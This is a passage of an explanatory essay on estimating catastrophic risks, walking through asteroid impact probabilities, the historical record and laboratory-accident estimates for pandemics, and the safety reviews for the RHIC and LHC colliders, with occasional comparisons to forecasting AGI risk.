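Scientists can also estimate how often asteroids in general strike Earth. One method is to date craters and other traces of old impacts and work out how large the objects were. Another is to use sky surveys to count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, then calculate how often an asteroid on such an orbit should collide with Earth. If there were 100 asteroids of a certain size, each with a one in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, one would hit every 10 million years on average.

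*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that compares six hazards for the US government, gives three such return periods. An object about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, hits Earth roughly every 100 years. A 300-metre object, large enough to devastate a country, hits about every 100,000 years, and a 3 km object, which would have global effects, hits about every 10 million years.

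A return period of 100 years doesn't mean that an impact is due a century after the last one. If impacts occur independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the return period. Over a century that gives 63% for the 30-metre objects, 0.1% for the 300-metre ones and 0.001% for the largest. So for a global catastrophe from an asteroid this century, the evidence really does support a small number.

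These are base rates, and their reference class is undisputed, unlike AGI's. But they describe an average period, and astronomers can replace them once they know a particular asteroid's orbit. IT-Online (2025) reported ESA's statement that an asteroid of 40 to 100 metres hits Earth every few thousand years. If that means every 3,000 years, the chance in any one year is about 0.03%. At its peak, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 alone would hit Earth on a single day was a hundred times that, and a week later it was almost zero.

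### Acting at 1%

Space agencies and astronomers agreed on when to act long before 2024. IAWN issues a warning once an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where space agencies discuss how to deflect asteroids, starts to consider missions when the chance is above 1%, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. IAWN (2025) mentions an agreed threshold of 10% for preparations on the ground, such as evacuation plans.

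2024 YR4 crossed the first two thresholds in late January 2025. IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise on 29 January, and the UN's space office passed it to member states the next day. Astronomers kept observing the asteroid, and at least 63 observatories and other facilities eventually contributed over 500 observations. A team won time on the Webb telescope while an Earth impact was still possible.

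SMPAG met a week after the warning. The asteroid had reached the group's threshold, but the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the group concluded it was "too early to take immediate action". Borzych explains that the asteroid would stay visible until April or May, so the agencies could wait for nearly all the data they were going to get and lose little time if the probability kept rising. Waiting was sensible, though the schedule was tighter than it might seem. A later study found that a spacecraft sent to inspect the asteroid could in theory have left in December 2025, but the engineer who led the study said that nobody can currently prepare such a mission that fast.

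The 1% threshold was a human choice that doesn't follow from physics, and it could have been 0.5% or 5%. Because people chose it in advance, they didn't have to argue about whether 1.3% was "low". They took the cheap steps (more telescope time, a letter to governments) while they still thought the danger would probably go away, and reserved the expensive ones in case the probability rose or time ran short.

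### Why it works for asteroids

The calculation depends on laws that physicists have tested for centuries, and it leaves out very little. Sunlight warms an asteroid, and the heat it gives off pushes it slightly off course, but de Wit and colleagues calculated that this added only 5% to their margin of error for 2032. The orbit also stays the same when NASA announces a 3% chance of impact, whereas customers who read that their bank is likely to collapse may cause the collapse by withdrawing their money. People could deflect an asteroid on purpose, but they would know they had done it.

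Analysts also get regular practice. Two or three times a year, a new asteroid receives a rating of 1 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact hazards from 0 to 10, and further observations usually lower the rating to 0. Smaller objects do hit Earth. In 2013, one about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. Analysts have therefore been able to check the theory of impacts without waiting for one that would end civilization.

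The decisive data on 2024 YR4 arrived almost eight years before the possible impact date, partly by luck. Several astronomers had thought the asteroid might fade from view with its impact probability still above 1%, and governments would then have had to decide before it returned in 2028 whether to prepare a mission. A radar measurement could have settled the question in the first days, but the only radar that could have reached the asteroid after 30 December, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, had collapsed in 2020.

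### What the calculation leaves out

Astronomers cannot compute the orbit of an asteroid they have not seen. ATLAS found 2024 YR4 only after its closest approach, and in earlier decades astronomers would have missed it or lost it before they knew its orbit. Borzych reports that two new observatories, Vera Rubin and NEO Surveyor, should together discover about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current instruments do. That will leave fewer objects undetected, but de Wit and colleagues warn that many of the new finds will be small and will fade before anyone can track them well. Astronomers may then have more asteroids with an impact probability of about 1% and no quick way to refine that estimate.

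Comets are even harder to assess, because one that falls in from the outer solar system for the first time may be visible for only months or a few years before it reaches Earth. Willis and colleagues rate the evidence about comets well below the evidence about asteroids.

The damage is also much less certain than the orbit. In January 2025 astronomers knew only that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide. At the same speed and density, a 90-metre object carries about eleven times the energy of a 40-metre one. The Webb telescope later narrowed the range to 53–67 metres, which still leaves a factor of two in energy. In the terms used earlier for AGI, astronomers can estimate the arrival factor very well from gravity, but they need models of blasts, buildings and people to estimate the harm factor.

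To predict the harm from a large impact, astronomers would also need to know how it would affect harvests, trade and governments, which no one can work out from an orbit. Even the warning about 2024 YR4 had effects that astronomers couldn't control. NASA declined to publish a detailed map of where the asteroid might land, because a 1% chance of impact meant it would almost certainly miss everyone on the map. An amateur put a fairly accurate map online, a newspaper redrew it and wrongly added several countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

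## Pandemics: natural outbreaks with a record, laboratory accidents without one

The term "pandemic risk" covers both natural pandemics and those that begin with a virus made more contagious in a laboratory. Researchers can estimate the chance of a natural pandemic by counting past ones, because epidemics have killed large numbers of people for centuries and there is usually a rough record of the deaths. They can do this even though biologists can't calculate where the next new virus will appear, as astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be. Nobody can estimate the chance of a laboratory pandemic by counting, because there are at most one or two past cases, and those are disputed.

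### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled the record of natural outbreaks in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. To study severity, they left out epidemics that were still under way, such as HIV and Covid-19, and everything after 1945, when vaccines and new drugs began to end outbreaks early. That left 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They had a duration and a death toll for 182 of these, and knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each.

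They measured each epidemic by its intensity,

*i* = deaths / (duration in years × world population),

and found that one curve fits nearly all of them, from plague to influenza. With *i* in deaths per thousand people per year, the share of epidemics at least as intense as *i* is

*H*(*i*) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.40).

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics with an intensity above 0.001, where the curve begins. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7, for which the formula gives a share of about 0.35%, or one epidemic in 285. Multiplying that share by the number of new epidemics in a year gives a yearly probability. Marani and colleagues put the present chance of an event like 1918 at 0.25% a year, which implies about 0.7 new epidemics a year in 2000–2019.

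The curve has a heavy tail, meaning that epidemics become rarer only slowly as they get more intense. In its upper part, epidemics at least ten times as intense are still about a fifth as common. Human height varies much less, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Someone who looked only at ordinary outbreaks and assumed that their sizes varied the way heights do would conclude that the 1918 flu pandemic was almost impossible.

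The average wait for an extreme epidemic depends a good deal on the assumptions:

| Event | Assumption | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Like 1918 | New epidemics as frequent as around 1918 | 91 years |
| Like 1918 | As frequent as in 2000–2019 | 400 years |
| Like 1918 | Three times as frequent as in 2000–2019 | 127 years |
| Like 1918 | Older method, frequency never changes | 235 years |
| Like Covid-19 | Its recorded death rate | 59 years |
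| Like Covid-19 | Eight times that rate, as if nobody had intervened | 209 years |

The study's best-known result is that a person has a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like Covid-19. This comes from the last row, 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100, assuming a 100-year lifetime. The factor of eight in that row comes from models of what would have happened in some countries without lockdowns and quarantine. If "like Covid-19" instead means the recorded death rate, the same formula gives 82%.

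Marani and colleagues also tested how much bad record-keeping could affect their estimate. They randomly changed every historical intensity by up to 50%, up or down, refitted the curve 10,000 times, and got a range of 332 to 489 years around their original 400. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the past is a poor guide to the future. The severity data predate antibiotics and intensive care, but also passenger jets.

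For a pandemic like the one in 1918, the defensible range is roughly 0.25% to 1.1% a year, which Sunstein would call bounded uncertainty. This range is much wider than the one for 2024 YR4, but narrow enough to help a health ministry plan its hospitals.

The record is much less useful for estimating the risk of human extinction. Extending the curve to a pandemic that kills half the world's population in a year gives roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. But the fitted data stop at about ten deaths per thousand people per year, far below the 500 per thousand in that scenario. Nobody has seen an epidemic anywhere near that intensity, so the figure comes from the shape of the formula alone.

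### A virus made to spread

In the early 2000s, the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, looked for genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals. They wanted health agencies to be able to watch for those changes in nature. Both laboratories made H5N1 viruses that passed through the air between ferrets. Critics of this kind of work, which they call "gain-of-function" research, worried about what would happen if such a virus escaped.

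The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby tried to put a number on it. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. For the first factor they used US reports from 2004 to 2010. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections, and laboratories of all the levels covered had operated for 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year). That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second factor they took 5% to 60% from simple models of influenza. So

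P(pandemic) = 0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

They then estimated the deaths. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of humanity, and they let the share of infected people who die range from 1% to 60%:

deaths = 7 billion × (24% to 38%) × (1% to 60%) ≈ 20 million to 1.6 billion.

Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. (Their article first printed a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion for deaths in a pandemic, and *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected it.) They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, such as vaccinated staff and stricter containment, or too low, such as work in countries with weaker standards.

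Fouchier thought it was far too high. In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, went through the same chain with the precautions of his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection in 70,000 worker-years. He divided that by ten for sealed cabinets, training and the rule that staff handle animals in pairs. He then allowed for a vaccine that prevents 65% of infections and a drug that prevents 80% of the rest:

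P(infection) < 1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per worker-year.

Fouchier also began with 5% to 60% for the chance of spread, but cut it by a factor of 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus. He cut it by another 100 because a worker in quarantine would meet at most one person instead of about a hundred, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to humans:

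P(spread, given infection) < (5% to 60%) × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00025% to 0.003%.

Ten people had access to his laboratory. He multiplied these figures together and concluded that one of the ten would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. He called that risk negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

### Where a factor of 40 million comes from

Put on the same basis, per laboratory-year, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million:

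| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Fouchier's figure is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate from US reports | 0.2% | under 0.014% | 14 |
| Cabinets, training, working in pairs | no change | × 0.1 | 10 |
| Vaccine | no change | × 0.35 | 3 |
| Antiviral drug | no change | × 0.2 | 5 |
| Spread from an untreated case | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | same |
| Less virus given off | no change | × 0.01 | 100 |
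| Quarantine | no change | × 0.01 | 100 |
| Adaptation to ferrets | no change | × 0.5 | 2 |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

No single step accounts for the gap, since even the largest disagreements are only a factor of 100. A person could find every line of Fouchier's column reasonable. Cowen worried that people multiply too few doubts in long arguments and end up too frightened. Here a long chain of precautions could make people too calm, if the precautions are weaker than they look or tend to fail together.

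In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that many workers in the US reports had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was counting some of that protection twice. They thought the drug and vaccine together reduced the amount of virus a patient gives off by a factor closer to 5 to 8 than to 100. They also called his factors for cabinets and quarantine arbitrary, because he had no data to support them.

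The quarantine, the extra treatment and the reduction in virus all depend on somebody noticing the exposure. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The recipients had no reason to take that laboratory's precautions. Suppose exposure goes unnoticed in 1% of infections, and neither of Fouchier's two reductions, each a factor of 100, applies to those cases. The overall chance of spread is then about a hundred times his figure, because the unnoticed cases contribute nearly all the risk.

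His use of the zero viral infections is also weaker than it looks. If the true rate is *p* per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in *N* laboratory-years is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. With *N* = 2,044, zero infections is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby began with. High-containment laboratories spent fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years on viruses, so the actual limit is higher.

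Lipsitch and Inglesby also noticed a tension in the argument about ferrets. Fouchier had earlier described his virus as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make, and the experiments were meant to identify mutations that would let bird flu spread among people. If the ferret virus turns out to be mild in humans, the experiments are safer but less useful as warnings. If only one in four such viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, a modest reduction compared with a factor of 40 million, and three out of four alarms based on the mutations would be false.

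A third party's calculation shows how much the expected number of deaths depends on the chance that an infection spreads. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years, which gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Assuming a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic, he got 4,200 expected deaths. With a chance of spread of one in 100,000, which is closer to Fouchier's figure, the same calculation gives less than one expected death. Fouchier objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions, and that Klotz had given no reason for his 10%.

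But Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, conceded that his factor of ten for the cabinets and training was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that no biosafety measure can stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. These concessions make one in 33 billion hard to defend, though they don't show that Lipsitch and Inglesby had the right number.

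Someone who still finds Fouchier 99% convincing can't adopt his estimate as her own. If she gives the remaining 1% of her confidence to the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, her probability of a pandemic is about one in a million per laboratory-year. That is more than 30,000 times Fouchier's upper estimate, and if a pandemic would kill 20 million people, it means 20 expected deaths a year for each laboratory.

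The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. Fouchier had claimed that research has never started a virus pandemic. CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) called this hard to reconcile with evidence about an H1N1 influenza strain in an article Kawaoka co-wrote. H1N1 reappeared in 1977 after two decades, and some researchers blame a laboratory accident. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened in 1977, and that containment was poor then and scientists were testing live strains on people. Whether Covid-19 began in a laboratory is also in dispute. Research may therefore have started zero, one or two pandemics, and any base rate depends mostly on how one judges these two disputes.

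### "No clear evidence", January 2020

Alexander uses the early assurances about the coronavirus as an example of treating missing proof as safety. On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. The investigators had 41 confirmed cases in Wuhan, many in people connected with one seafood market, and had reported no infections among health workers. The same day, Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that limited transmission was possible, especially within families. Wuhan's health commission also said limited transmission was possible but called the risk of sustained spread low.

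On 20 January the physician Zhong Nanshan, who led a team of government experts, said on Chinese state television that the virus was spreading between people and that medical staff had caught it. The WHO sent a mission to Wuhan and said on 22 January that the evidence suggested human-to-human transmission there. The authorities locked down the city the next day. Chinese researchers later traced spread among close contacts back to mid-December.

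The WHO's sentence was an accurate report of what investigators had found. But they had been looking for only about two weeks, mainly among patients ill enough to be in hospital, and would have missed many mild cases. The investigators also had a base rate, since SARS and MERS, the two closest precedents, both spread between people. Suppose someone began with an 80% chance that the new virus did too, and thought that two weeks of searching would turn up clear evidence 30% of the time if it did. Finding no such evidence should have lowered her estimate only to about 74%, so she could accept the WHO's sentence and still think transmission was likely.

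### Policy without a number

The US government has regulated enhanced pathogens for more than a decade without settling which estimate is right.

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues acted before the government did, agreeing in January 2012 to stop the H5N1 work for 60 days. They did not end the moratorium until a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Officials found that the pause might affect 18 of the more than 250 National Institutes of Health (NIH) projects on those viruses.

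Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause, and part of their case didn't need a precise probability. They argued that the dangerous experiments should be compared with other influenza research, much of which carries almost no risk of a pandemic, and credited only with their extra benefit. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) made this argument from research ethics in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Under the Nuremberg Code, experiments that endanger human life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method can provide. Even a tiny chance of a pandemic is therefore too much to accept if safer work would do as well, but the size of the chance matters if the experiments would save many lives that nothing else could. A laboratory that saved 1,000 extra lives a year would justify a risk of up to 1 in 20,000 a year of a pandemic that killed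 20 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the risk are all above that, and Fouchier's are far below it.

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause and began to review proposals case by case. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its framework covered enhanced pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans. Astronomers use a 1% threshold for asteroid warnings, but the framework set no numerical threshold and left reviewers to decide what "likely" meant. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign off on approvals. Those changes wouldn't produce an agreed probability, but they would let outsiders see what reviewers had assumed.

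In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy on dangerous pathogen research across the agencies that fund it. The day before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order also ended such funding in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, and the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

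So a government can act before the experts agree, but its policy has shifted between pausing the work and reviewing it as administrations and public worry changed. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can say in advance what evidence would end a pause.

### How far the comparison with AGI goes

The chance of a laboratory pandemic, unlike an asteroid's orbit, depends on what people do, including how many laboratories study dangerous pathogens, how carefully they work and whether a government stops funding the research. It may also come to depend on how much AI helps people who want to make a pathogen. The risk from AGI depends on people's actions too, so a forecaster has to predict what developers and governments will do, partly in response to such forecasts.

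People design both AGI and enhanced viruses, so old records are hard to apply to them. Natural H5N1 may be a poor guide to a version that has been passed through ferrets, just as today's AI may be a poor guide to AGI. The people who know most about the safeguards also tend to have a stake in how the risk is judged. Fouchier knew his laboratory's safety cabinets and procedures better than his critics did, but he was also defending his own research. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a clear personal stake to direct the risk assessment, which is harder when the people inside the laboratories have most of the relevant knowledge.

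The virus dispute rests on better evidence than arguments about AGI do. Researchers have measured how many people influenza infects, how well the drugs work and how often laboratory workers fall ill, and past pandemics show that a new virus can kill tens of millions. Fouchier and his critics also agreed about which factors to multiply, so they could identify data that would narrow their disagreement. For example, Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to break down its accident reports by biosafety level because that would give both sides a proper denominator. People who disagree about whether AGI would cause a catastrophe often disagree about which steps would lead to one, so they have no comparable data to request.

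## Collider safety reviews: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Unlike Fouchier and his critics, physicists who had to rule out a disaster at a particle collider had no past accidents to count, but they had much better theory. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That summer the physicist Frank Wilczek compared a "strangelet", which the collider might conceivably make, to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, and reporters began asking whether the machine could destroy the Earth. Opponents raised the question again in 2008, when they sued to stop the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

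Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would contain a third. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and absorb them, growing until it had converted the whole planet. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for this, each of which they thought unlikely: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, the collider must be able to make one, and its charge must be negative. People also worried that a collider might make a black hole that swallows the Earth, or set off "vacuum decay", a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

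### What cosmic rays have already tested

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy planets, they should have done so by now. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the review that CERN commissioned, counted the cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy that have struck the Earth since it formed:

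5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²².

Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the detector's planned lifetime. Cosmic rays striking Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and those striking all the stars in the visible universe have produced the equivalent of about 10³¹.

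The comparison has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a planet that is standing still, so whatever the collision makes keeps flying at great speed, and a strangelet would probably break up before it could stop. In a collider two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might come to rest in the building. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives

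P(catastrophe) < 10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The physicist Adrian Kent noticed that this was wrong, because at their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years is 63%. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent also multiplied the bound for RHIC's planned ten years by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula reportedly called Kent's multiplication "absurd".

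The true risk may be far below the bound, though. The supernova record is compatible with zero risk, and Kent thought the risk was zero if current theory was right. He objected that the bound alone was too high to reassure anyone. British policy on nuclear waste did not accept more than a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. If six billion lives are at stake, the same expected loss allows a risk of only about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Asteroid specialists had agreed on their thresholds before 2024 YR4 was discovered, but nobody had agreed on one for colliders.

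Jaffe and colleagues first described some of their bounds, including one of about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped that description after Kent objected, and their revised review relies mainly on theory.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

A safety review that arrives at one in a billion has worked out the risk on the assumption that its reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what probability a reader should then give to the catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the safety argument is sound and ¬A means that it isn't, then

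P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

The review supplies only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose that is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The answer is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the review's figure. The second term contributes 99.9% of it, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. That figure could be right for P(X|A), but nobody can be sure enough of an argument to use the same figure for P(X).

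Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

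Ord and colleagues estimate how common serious flaws are, starting with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

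These figures are only a rough guide to physics. A team with months to check its work should make fewer slips than staff on a busy ward, and most of the statistical errors were in rounding or copying, which rarely change a conclusion. But the risk of error grows with the length of an argument. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is 0.3%. Even Kent, writing about careless risk figures, miscopied one by a factor of two and corrected it twelve years later.

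The collider reviews also contained a flaw. Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of vacuum decay at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, because nature had already made about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions without triggering it. But if one of those collisions had triggered it, nobody would be here to observe the result. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed this out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, after RHIC had been running for five years. They argued that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth, and they used this to derive a new upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

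Kent then found what he called a "fundamental error" in the repair. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* explains that if a disaster can strike a planet only after it has formed, planets that formed early and late are equally likely to survive for any given length of time, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how often the disaster happens. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date only for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planet formed there. Their bound also assumes that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, but Kent pointed out that the factor is only 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review.

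### Which way doubt moves an estimate

The probability of an event, P(X), is an average of its probability if the argument is sound, P(X|A), and its probability if the argument is flawed, P(X|¬A), weighted by how likely the argument is to be sound. When a review puts the probability at one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt about the argument usually raises the estimate. Doubt lowers an estimate that is close to certainty, and it barely changes a moderate one if the chance of a flaw is small.

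There is no accepted theory of AGI, so the chance that an argument about its risk is flawed is not small. Suppose one person argues that AGI is 99% certain to cause a catastrophe, and another argues that the chance is one in a million. Each admits a 20% chance that her argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 10% if it were. The first should believe the risk is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 81%. The second should believe it is about 2%, which is 20,000 times the figure she argued for. Fouchier's risk estimate of one in 33 billion rose for the same reason when a reader gave even 1% weight to his critics' view.

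But the 10% in this example is invented, and the formula can't supply it. With an argued risk of one in a billion and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the answer depends almost entirely on the risk if the argument is flawed:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

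In the first row, doubting the argument makes no difference, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If a student makes a mistake in proving that seven is prime, seven is still prime. So someone who finds a flaw in a safety case still needs a reason to think the danger is real. Knowing that the experts might be wrong isn't enough to estimate how likely the harm is if they are.

### The physicists' replies

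Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, and Mangano objected, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord answered that he meant it only for experiments that might threaten humanity's survival. A correction to the article gives his overall estimate of the risk from the LHC as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, his estimate implies a 0.1% to 10% chance of disaster when the argument is flawed, which is a high probability to assume for a disaster that no accepted theory predicts.

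Mangano had a point, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a pencil could do it, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two cancel out. Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* makes a similar point by joking that invisible aliens may destroy the Earth if we fail to switch on the LHC. Colliders are different because physicists have described ways they could cause a disaster, however unlikely, and could examine each one.

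In *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, the physicist Michael Peskin makes the stronger reply that no actual theory leads to a dangerous black hole, and that the problem appears only after a series of guesses about how existing theories might fail. Jaffe and colleagues argue similarly that a critic can get around the bounds from the Moon and the stars by assuming that strangelets behave in just the wrong way, but that this assumption doesn't make RHIC any more likely to produce one.

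Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw, P(X|¬A), must be below 0.15%. They think it would be "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. The four conditions for a strangelet disaster provide the beginnings of such an argument. If each still had only a 10% chance after the safety argument failed, the chance of all four would be 0.01%, well under the limit. But one mistake about how quarks behave could make several of the conditions true together, so multiplying their chances may give too low a figure. The calculation still gives a reason for choosing a particular number, which "we really don't know" does not.

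Reviewers can also add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. CERN's safety case on black holes uses this approach. In theory, a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once, but no experiment has directly detected the radiation that would cause this. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth and Sun would already have trapped billions of charged black holes produced by cosmic rays, with no visible effect. A neutral black hole produced by cosmic rays could be fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it. If such black holes were dangerous, they should have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers see many that are over a billion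 years old.

In 1999 the Brookhaven review dismissed the risk of black holes mainly because gravity between particles is far too weak to form them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind this argument, and by 2001 physicists were hoping to see microscopic black holes at the LHC. The argument had lost much of its force within a couple of years, but the conclusion survived because other arguments still supported it. Kent warns that such arguments are rarely fully independent, since interpreting observations of stars also requires theory. Cosmic-ray data are also scarcer at higher energies. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to redo the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

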